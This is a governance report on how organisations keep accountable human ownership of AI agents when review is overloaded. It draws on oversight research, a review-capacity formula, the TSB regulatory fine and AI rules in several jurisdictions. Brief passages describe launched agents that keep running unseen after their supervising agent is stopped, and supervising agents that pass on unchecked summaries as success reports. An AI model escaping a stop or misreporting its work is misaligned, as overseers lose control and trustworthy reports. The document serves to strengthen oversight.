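# Accountable ownership of AI agents when review is overloaded, evidence weakens or overrides become routine

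## What an accountable owner is and how review becomes overloaded

An accountable owner is the person or unit that answers for the results of a system working on an organisation's behalf and has the power to change, restrict or stop it. Companies have long named such owners for payment systems, trading software and outsourced services. AI agents make the job harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a large language model inside software that runs a loop. The model produces a next step, the software carries it out with the tools it has, and the outcome goes back to the model. Commercial coding agents already start further agents to work on parts of a task in parallel, so one request from one employee can set off a long series of actions that nobody watches as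 they happen.

The owner answers for the whole delegated system, which consists of one or more agents or automated tools, their permissions, the automatic checks on their output and the people who review that output. The definition includes the reviewers because the organisation chooses them, sets their workload and tells them what to look at. If their review stops working, the delegated system is defective, just as it would be if a model were faulty.

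### Owner, reviewer, operator and supplier

When an insurer buys an agent to draft decisions on small claims, the software company that sold it is the supplier, and the IT team that manages its credentials and settings is the operator. The claims handlers who read the drafts before they go out are reviewers, people who check particular outputs or actions. The head of claims is the owner, having decided that the agent could handle small claims and having the power to reverse that decision. A small firm may give one person several of these roles, but they remain different jobs. For example, a reviewer can correctly approve every draft even if nobody has asked whether the agent should handle injury claims at all.

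Job titles and software labels are a poor guide to who holds which role. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's product for managing agent identities, an "owner" is an optional technical administrator who manages configuration and credentials. Every agent identity must also have a "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should continue to exist. A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot change its settings. Microsoft's sponsor is therefore roughly the accountable owner as defined above, and its owner is an operator.

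In the same product, ownership can easily become nominal. An employee who creates an agent through an application automatically becomes its sponsor if the request names nobody else, and one agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors. Either arrangement fills the sponsor field without ensuring that anyone oversees the agent. Reid and colleagues call for a named owner who oversees each agent's configuration and behaviour, and a record that connects the agent's actions to that owner. That connection is lost when agents act through an account shared by several people, or when the logs omit the person for whom each task ran.

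### Why the duty to answer stays with the owner

Whoever hands a task to an agent keeps the duty to explain a bad result and put it right, largely because the agent cannot take on that duty. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability deter people but cannot deter software whose identity may last only as long as the task. A supplier can accept liability for defects by contract, but it did not decide which claims the insurer would send to the agent or how many handlers would read the drafts. Regulators have reasoned similarly about older technology, and have fined a bank executive over an outsourced system.

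None of this helps if the named owner has no means of doing the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions under which a person who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks. The person needs causal power, meaning that some available action would make a real difference; epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to see when to take it; self-control, meaning that they can choose that action and carry it through; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. If they are right, an owner appointed without those three can be blamed when something goes wrong but is not morally responsible for it.

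Sterz and colleagues had in mind the person who supervises a running system, but their conditions also apply fairly directly to an owner. An owner needs information about the review as well as the output: how many items people checked, how long they spent, and which errors they missed. An owner also needs authority, because one who cannot cut an agent's permissions or release money for reviewers can only complain. Having enough time is part of the self-control condition. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An executive with forty systems and an hour a week for all of them is no better placed to oversee them.

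An accountable owner also needs the power to stop an agent. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's decisions by default. With agents, the button can fail in a new way. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running, unseen. Stopping a supervising agent therefore has to stop the agents it launched too.

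In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An owner who feels unconnected to an outcome can still owe an explanation for it, but seems unlikely to look for problems.

### Three warning signs and six responses

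An owner has to notice three changes. Review becomes overloaded when the items awaiting a check need more reviewer time than the organisation has. Evidence weakens when the tests, logs and reports that reach the owner no longer reliably show whether the work is right. Overrides become routine when people reject or replace the system's output as a normal part of using it.

Six responses are open to the owner, alone or in combination:

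- Narrow the eligible tasks, by tightening the rule on which work may go to the agents or may proceed without a person.
- Improve verification, so that each check takes less time or catches more.
- Reduce the agents' authority, meaning what they may write, spend, send or deploy without asking.
- Add review capacity, usually by hiring or training people.
- Redesign roles, so that the right people review and have reason to do it well.
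- Stop, preferably under a stopping rule: a condition, set in advance, that suspends delegation.

### Overrides, routine approvals and going round the check

An override is a person's decision to reject or replace what the system proposed or did. A routine approval is given by habit, without a check that could have led to refusal. Staff bypass a check when they avoid it altogether, for example by merging code under an emergency exemption when there is no emergency, or by borrowing the login of a colleague with wider permissions. People often call this "overriding" too, which causes confusion because the three need different remedies. Only someone who overrides has judged the output and found it unsatisfactory.

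They also appear differently in the records. Overrides appear as rejections, routine approvals look the same as approvals given after a real review, and bypasses may not appear at all. If reviewers at a firm accept 98 per cent of what its agents produce, the agents may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading, and the firm can't tell which from the percentage alone.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers some ways to tell these apart. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people facing repeated permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Signs of it would include review time that falls while the approval rate stays constant, review time that doesn't rise when the agents' work gets more complicated, and disagreement that declines with hours on shift. The more direct test is to plant known errors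 in the output and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues also recommend this test, and they suggest giving people plenty of time to find problems in a sample of past cases, then checking how many of those problems reviewers miss under normal load.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. Reviewers with a target for rejections, for example, would find things to reject. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to gain nothing from the approval, which rules out the fairly common practice of teams checking output that their own deadlines depend on.

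### Automation bias

Automation bias can also make approval routine, as fatigue can. It is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces a definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

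*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on how correct and incorrect software warnings affect prescribing errors. Correct warnings reduced errors by 58.8 per cent compared with a control condition without the software, while incorrect warnings increased them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to warn participants, they missed 28.7 per cent more errors than participants without it, which suggests that an imperfect check can be worse than none.

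*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. The AI system was simulated, so these figures are not error rates for a working clinic.

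Other experiments find a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed pathology samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in another 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the experts' answers in those cases less accurate. That comparison rests on descriptive statistics alone because there were so few cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the accountability of the user, which an owner can at least partly control.

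People can also trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a West Point sample with members of the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The study measured only commission errors, so it doesn't cover problems that people miss when a system fails to flag them. Even so, the result gives owners reason to interpret override counts carefully. A rising count may mean that the agents have got worse or that reviewers are rejecting good work. Someone has to examine a sample of the rejected items to find out which.

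### When review no longer fits into the time available

Alert, expert reviewers will still fail if there is too much to review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need accountable review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available in that period at that depth. Substantive review is possible only if

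V × L ≤ C.

The left side is the review load and the right side is the review capacity. Both depend on how deep the review must be, so an hour from a reviewer who is exhausted or does not know the code adds less than a full hour to C.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 software changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review. Review then needs 333 hours a week, and the company has 500 reviewer hours available. Later the agents produce 2,000 changes a week, and each takes 30 minutes because the changes are larger. Review now needs 1,000 hours, but the company still has only 500. The coverage ratio, available hours (C) divided by the number of changes (V) times the hours each takes (L), has fallen to one half. The increase in volume alone would have raised the need to 667 hours, and the longer review time alone would have raised it to exactly the 500 available, but together they tripled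 it.

Reviewers who have time for only half of 2,000 changes can check 1,000 properly and approve the rest without a proper check, or they can give all 2,000 half the time they need. The second option looks better in the records because every change has a reviewer's name against it. As evidence of what happens when time is short, Naito cites patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

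Overload is hard to see because an owner who watches the weekly count of caught errors may see no change. Suppose that 2 per cent of changes contain an error and that a full review catches 80 per cent of those errors. At first, the agents make 20 errors a week, of which reviewers catch 16 and miss 4. After the growth, the agents make 40 errors a week. If reviewers fully check only half of the changes, they still catch 16 errors but miss 24.

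The six responses act on different parts of the inequality:

| Response | Term it alters | Effect when 2,000 changes need 30 minutes each and 500 hours are available |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the eligible tasks | V | Taking half the changes away from the agents cuts the load to 500 hours |
| Improve verification | L | Automatic checks that halve the reading time cut the load to 500 hours |
| Reduce authority | V, up or down | Load falls if the agents drop some actions, and rises if they now ask first |
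| Add capacity | C | Another 500 hours of competent review restores full coverage |
| Redesign roles | C, sometimes L | Moving 500 hours of experts' time from writing to reviewing does the same |
| Stop | V | New load falls to zero, and one week clears one week's backlog of 500 hours |

Narrowing eligibility lowers V only if the agents get less work. A rule that sends more of their existing output to a person for review raises V. Meta instead lowered V by widening eligibility. It removed human review from low-risk code changes, an approach that depends on identifying those changes correctly. Reducing authority has a benefit that the inequality leaves out, which is that an error that slips past review does less damage when the agent could only propose the change.

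Improving verification may also save less work than expected. Naito divides L into triage (working out what kind of statement or item this is and which standard therefore applies), judgment, and response (the work that follows the verdict). Better models mainly reduce the work of judgment, while the work of response grows with the number of outputs the organisation accepts. If the new check is an AI model, somebody must also establish that it is reliable before its approval can replace a person's.

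### Why extra reviewers buy a fixed amount of time

So far the load has been a snapshot. Naito next lets it grow at a compound annual rate g, which combines growth in the number of items with growth in the time each one takes. If volume rises by 20 per cent a year and time per item by 10 per cent, the load rises by 32 per cent. With fixed capacity, the load reaches the limit after ln(C/W) / ln(1+g) years, where W is the load today. Multiplying capacity by k therefore postpones that date by

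ln k / ln(1+g) years.

If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the reviewers (k = 2) delays overload by 2.6 years, whatever the size of the department. If the load doubles every year, the delay is one year. A permanent 95 per cent cut in the load, which few organisations could hope for, delays overload by 11.4 years at 30 per cent growth. Hiring the same number of reviewers each year also delays overload but does not prevent it, because a compounding load eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount.

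Slowing growth from a rate g to a lower rate h multiplies the time remaining by ln(1+g) / ln(1+h), and if growth stops altogether the load never reaches the limit. Naito concludes that lasting relief has to come from the growth rate. That seems right over a long period, but it can mislead an owner who is short of time now. If the load at the company with 333 hours of load and 500 of capacity grows by 30 per cent a year, it reaches the limit in about a year and a half. Halving the growth rate to 15 per cent extends that to 2.9 years, whereas doubling the reviewers extends it to 4.2. But the next doubling takes 1,000 extra hours a week, where the first took 500, and adds the same 2.6 years. Once the load has passed the limit, slower growth can't bring it back under, so the owner has to cut V or L, or raise C.

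Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity, and nobody has yet measured where the limit lies in a particular office, though the records needed to do so often exist. An institution could plot each reviewer's workload against missed defects and later reversals, then keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise. Until someone does that, the 20 and 30 minutes in the example and the coverage ratio calculated from them are guesses.

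Naito's model also concerns a different setting, that of patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work and AI has made submitting easy. It excludes work whose correctness a mechanical check can establish, which rules out some software but far from all of it. It doesn't cover a company's own agents either, because submission there isn't open to everyone. The inequality still holds for these agents as arithmetic, but the prediction that overload must come does not, because an owner, unlike a patent office, can reduce submissions by telling the operator to run fewer agents.

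Reid and colleagues describe such a cap. The organisation fixes a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer and each level of risk, and when the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or wait for more reviewers. Setting the limit in hours is probably better than setting it in items. Naito expects a limit on the number of filings to lead applicants to pack more into each one, and employees who direct agents would have the same incentive to bundle three changes into one. A limit in hours protects reviewers whatever the size of the items, but it does not reduce demand. If colleagues keep asking for more than the reviewers can check, the queue keeps growing, so an owner who sets a cap also has to decide which requests to turn down.

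## A bank executive fined over an outsourced system

In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over one weekend. The customer data was transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, over his supervision of the company that built and ran the platform. According to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023), this was the PRA's first penalty for a breach of its conduct rules for senior managers.

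The regulator set out, almost day by day, what evidence a named owner accepted from a delegate and why that evidence was not good enough. That makes the case relevant here, although it was not about AI.

### What Abarca owned and what the supplier did

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' platform under a contract that allowed this until 2024. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB then hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build, test and operate that version. Abarca had run one of those subsidiaries before he joined TSB in October 2015.

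According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make services unstable. Another senior manager shared the bank's duties on outsourcing, but a written division of those duties assigned SABIS to him.

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important functions. TSB had no contracts with them, so it depended on SABIS to manage them. In October 2017 a monthly risk report warned TSB's board that the bank still could not understand the risks in what SABIS would provide, including those from subcontractors. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not have enough visibility of the subcontractors.

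TSB had other warnings. It had already moved a few services to the new platform, including faster payments, the mobile app and cash machines, and every move had run into problems. That October, Abarca and other executives wrote a report which found that some incidents came from defects missed in testing, and that recovery had been too slow. TSB still did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

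### The assurance he accepted

With the migration a few weeks away, TSB asked SABIS for comfort that the platform would meet the agreed service levels. The final decisions followed quickly:

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asks critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca, with confirmations from three of the four critical subcontractors and some tests unfinished |
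| 10 April | The fourth confirmation arrives, and the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
| 12 April | TSB gives Lloyds notice, which ends that option |
| 17 April | SABIS completes the outstanding tests, and Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is prepared |
| 18 April | The board considers the recommendation to proceed |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates |

SABIS wrote of the unfinished tests that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The PRA concluded that the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations were, to some extent, statements of good intention or expectation rather than of fact about completed work. All but one of the confirmations mentioned tasks or tests still to be done. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined the confirmations critically or simply passed them on.

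Abarca's own statement to the board dealt with SABIS in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers. Those papers included a 972-page memorandum dated four days before the meeting. At two minutes a page, a director would have needed more than 32 hours to read it. The PRA did not criticise the memorandum's length in its notice to Abarca, but directors with that much to read were bound to depend on short statements from executives. A caveat missing from Abarca's paragraph was therefore unlikely to reach them.

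The PRA's criticisms amount to a fairly short list of things he should have obtained:

- a formal reassessment of SABIS's ability and capacity after the early services ran into trouble;
- evidence of which preparations SABIS and its critical subcontractors had finished;
- evidence that SABIS tested, monitored and controlled its subcontractors' work properly;
- up-to-date confirmations from SABIS and the subcontractors before he gave his own assurance to the board.

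None of this required him to inspect the code himself.

### The Senior Managers regime and reasonable steps

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which came into force for banks in March 2016, is meant to make clear which individual was responsible for what. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out the areas that person answers for, and the bank keeps a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. In Abarca's case, these documents made it hard to argue that SABIS was someone else's responsibility.

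The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 adds a duty of responsibility. To act against a senior manager under this duty, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

The PRA relied on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 rather than that duty. The rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements, in this case the PRA's outsourcing rules. Both the duty and the rule depend on reasonable steps, so a system failure alone doesn't make the system's owner liable. The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside the "range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. That standard allows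 competent people to supervise a supplier in different ways, but the PRA expected more care here because the programme was large and complex.

The PRA set the penalty at £116,600, 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000. A 30 per cent discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines to two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023), and £32.7 million in redress to customers, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

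### What stays with an owner after delegation

The PRA's position was that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". In practice, four jobs stayed with Abarca after SABIS took over the work.

He still had to be satisfied that the delegate was suitable. The PRA did not penalise him for the choice of SABIS, but it held that a shared parent company does not remove the need to assess a supplier's ability, capacity, resources and organisation. It also found that TSB had relied too heavily on SABIS because they belonged to the same group. A firm that adopts an agent mainly because it already buys its email from the same vendor is relying on an existing relationship in a similar way.

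He had to test the assurances he received. The most useful check on the SABIS letter was whether each sentence described something SABIS had done or something it expected to do. The same check works for an agent's report that a task is complete, and reviewers can often use the logs to make it.

The executive had to reassess the supplier, SABIS, as conditions changed. The early services gave TSB a small-scale trial of SABIS, and they went badly. An owner of agents might face a similar change when a pilot produces more corrections than expected, or when the underlying model has a new version. In either case, the owner should reconsider which tasks the agents may do.

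Finally, he had to escalate, which means telling the people above him what they needed to know to decide. Abarca reported a conclusion to the board without the caveats, and on 18 April the directors could still have chosen to wait. An owner does much the same by telling a board that "the agents passed their tests" when several tests have yet to run.

### How far the case applies to AI agents

An owner of AI agents has less to rely on than Abarca had. SABIS was a company that owed TSB duties under contract and remained responsible for its subcontractors' work, and someone there put their confidence in writing. An agent has no such duties, and when it reports success, no one has vouched for the report, not even the firm that sold the agent.

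That difference strengthens the case for checking. Contracts did not protect Abarca, because the PRA held that it was not enough for the subcontractors to be working under contracts that met its rules. If an owner has to question written assurances from companies with legal duties, an agent's summary seems to need at least as much scrutiny. The closest parallel is an agent that supervises others. If it condenses reports from the agents it launched into a single line, it is in SABIS's position, and the owner needs to know whether it checked those reports or only repeated them.

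Six months passed between the October 2017 report and the migration, which was ample time for a formal reassessment. But an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before a monthly committee meets, so the conditions that trigger a reassessment have to be set in advance and monitored by software. Agents are easier to test than suppliers, though. An owner can run an agent on the same hundred past cases every week, whereas TSB could rehearse its migration but carry it out only once.

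Agents are also easier to stop. After the migration, TSB found it essentially impossible to return to Lloyds' platform. The owner of an agent can often halt it in minutes, provided the stop reaches every agent it has launched. Because reasonable steps depend on what was possible, an owner who could have stopped an agent quickly and easily will probably find it harder to defend not doing so. But halting an agent doesn't recall a payment or restore a deleted record. For actions like these, the owner is in much the same position as TSB on 18 April, so the check has to come before the action.

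### What UK authorities said about AI in 2026

Singapore has written a framework specifically for AI agents, but the UK has so far relied on its general rules for financial firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee objected in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) to how little the regulators had said about applying those rules to AI. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, to publish guidance by the end of the year on accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes the second point as how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

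The FCA agreed in March to share examples of good and poor practice, but it ruled out new regulations. In a blog post that FOW (2026) quoted in June, an FCA official wrote, "We will rely on existing frameworks," and named the Senior Managers regime as one of them.

In July the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review anticipates AI systems that start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. Freshfields (2026) reports that Mills expected this shift to put the Senior Managers regime under increasing pressure. According to PwC, he recommended that the FCA track changes in AI systems' autonomy and clarify how the regime applies to these systems. He did not propose replacing the regime. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an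 AI governance framework* adds that the review treats firms as responsible for customer outcomes even when an AI system acts autonomously.

The FCA published the guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies in it and notes that the examples create no new requirements.

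Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA does not require senior managers to be experts in a model's technical detail, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area. The FCA also considers it good practice for them to own the risks from the design stage. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that instead deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, so nobody had a clear route for raising problems when they emerged.

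Other parts of the guidance recall the TSB case. The FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Mondaq adds that the FCA advised firms to consider seeking a contractual right to be notified when a vendor changes its model, which would tell an owner when to reassess. The FCA also cautioned against relying too much on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. If that person has to step in to prevent poor outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used.

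In a speech on the same day, the FCA said agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also plans a framework to cover the identity, delegated authority and accountability of agents in finance.

The committee's question about the level of assurance has a less definite answer. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued in November that the FCA's findings reveal little about what it expects. He has a point, since a manager can't learn where a regulator would set the minimum from examples that create no requirements. But the industry was also divided on what it wanted. In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from the industry body TheCityUK, some members favoured illustrative scenarios while others feared that any clarification would become rules.

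### Does personal liability create scapegoats?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. UK lawyers have raised a related worry about executives. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings.

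Parts of the TSB case support the objection. Sabadell drew up the original timetable and had bought TSB partly for the savings from migration. TSB's risk and audit functions gave the board their own opinions, and outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. The direct technical causes were largely configuration, capacity and coding problems, which Abarca did not create, so singling out one executive can look arbitrary.

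The reasonable-steps test concerns what the person could have done. Abarca could have asked for an updated letter, attached it to the board's papers or ordered a reassessment of SABIS. He could also influence the timing, since the PRA describes him as "instrumental" in the decision to postpone the migration from November 2017. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, he had causal power and knew enough to see that the tests were unfinished. The PRA fined him for the steps he did not take and did not treat the outage alone as proof of a breach. He also did not take the blame in the company's place, since TSB's fines were about 600 times his.

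This answer is persuasive for Abarca but less so for some future owners of AI agents. Suppose a bank names its head of lending as the owner of an agent that another department bought, but gives her no access to its logs and no authority to switch it off. Under the test, she should not be penalised for failing to do the impossible. But a regulator could still ask why she accepted the role, or why she didn't tell the board that she lacked those powers, and it would be asking after the failure, when the missing step is easier to see. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined where the range of reasonable responses ended, or how far a better letter would have reduced the disruption.

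Elish was writing mainly about operators close to the machine, and in a delegated system the reviewers are in that position. They can report that they are overloaded but usually can't reduce the load. The owner can, and a regulator applying the reasonable-steps test would have grounds to ask why the owner did not.

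## Written rules for owners in Singapore, US banking and government

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes a named individual responsible, and the regulator judges, usually after a failure, whether that person took reasonable steps. Other authorities have set out in more detail what oversight of an automated system should involve. Singapore has a framework for AI agents, US banking regulators have guidance on models, the US government has a memorandum that covers only federal agencies, and the EU has its AI Act. Of these four, only the memorandum imposes binding oversight duties that are already in effect.

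### Which texts bind, and whom

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, with a small update on 5 June. The framework offers best practice to any organisation that deploys agents, but it isn't law. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added material on the risks of several agents interacting, on managing changes to agents, and on staff losing the skills they would need if the agents failed. The most useful addition for an owner is the advice to track how often reviewers override agents and how long they take to respond.

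In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage their models. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

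A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an agent that reads the score and drafts the decision. The footnote tells banks to rely on their existing risk management and governance for such an agent. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same position in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

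The regulators have since been gathering information. The Daily Record (2026) reported that the three agencies planned to issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, without imposing new rules. The FDIC later published a separate request about its IT examinations that mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that by October all three agencies were asking banks how they approve, monitor and audit agents' actions and how they would shut an agent down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

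On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence" (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework creates no new expectations, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Many banks will probably prepare answers to its questions anyway, since their examiners may ask them.

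Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies but not private companies. Its strictest duties concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives disability benefits. OMB gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for these systems. It is unclear how a September 2026 executive order on "super intelligence" affects the memorandum, so an agency should confirm with OMB that the 2025 text still stands before relying on it.

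The EU AI Act is binding law, but its most relevant articles do not yet apply. Article 14 covers the design of human oversight for high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers the duties of organisations that use them. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so one that screens job applicants generally does, but one that drafts meeting notes does not.

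| Rule set | Binding? | Who is named | What to monitor | If oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework | No | The deploying organisation, with tasks divided among teams | Agents' actions, override rates and reviewers' response times | Refuse the action if nobody can approve it |
| SR 26-2 | No, and it excludes agents | The people responsible for key activities | Whether the model still performs as expected | Consider adjusting or redeveloping the model |
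| M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | A chief AI officer in each agency | Performance and harmful effects of high-impact AI | Discontinue non-compliant high-impact AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | The organisation, and the overseers it assigns | Operation, following the provider's instructions | Suspend use and notify others if people are at risk |

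### Who has to answer

IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior decision makers decide what agents may be used for and how problems are escalated, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the policies and report faults. This division covers the tasks but could still leave nobody accountable for an agent as a whole.

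The same framework gives a more precise example from PwC Singapore, where agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether that use is appropriate and has adequate human oversight. The owner is separate from the team that builds and monitors the application and from the subject specialists who review each draft.

IMDA's advice on agent identity is weaker. It recommends tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so an organisation that chooses that option needs a further record that links the agent to a person. A department can be an accountable owner only if someone in it has the power to stop the agent.

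Under SR 26-2, sound practice is to identify who is responsible for each key activity, from developing a model to monitoring it, but the guidance doesn't call for one person to answer for the model as a whole. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Under the OCC's November framework, examiners look at who monitors an AI system and who is accountable for it, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Steptoe adds that for uses with serious consequences, examiners may also consider whether the overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. These criteria come close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of epistemic access and causal power, and a bank can't meet them just by entering a name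 in a register.

M-25-21 requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who coordinates its use of AI and can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if they give written reasons. Operators of high-impact AI must have suitable training. One chief AI officer in a large department can't know every system well, so each system still needs an owner closer to the work.

The EU Act places its duties on organisations. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could meet the deployer's duty by appointing capable reviewers without making clear which executive decides whether to keep using the system. The company would still be liable, but it might be slow to act.

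### Where Singapore wants a person to approve

IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
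- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

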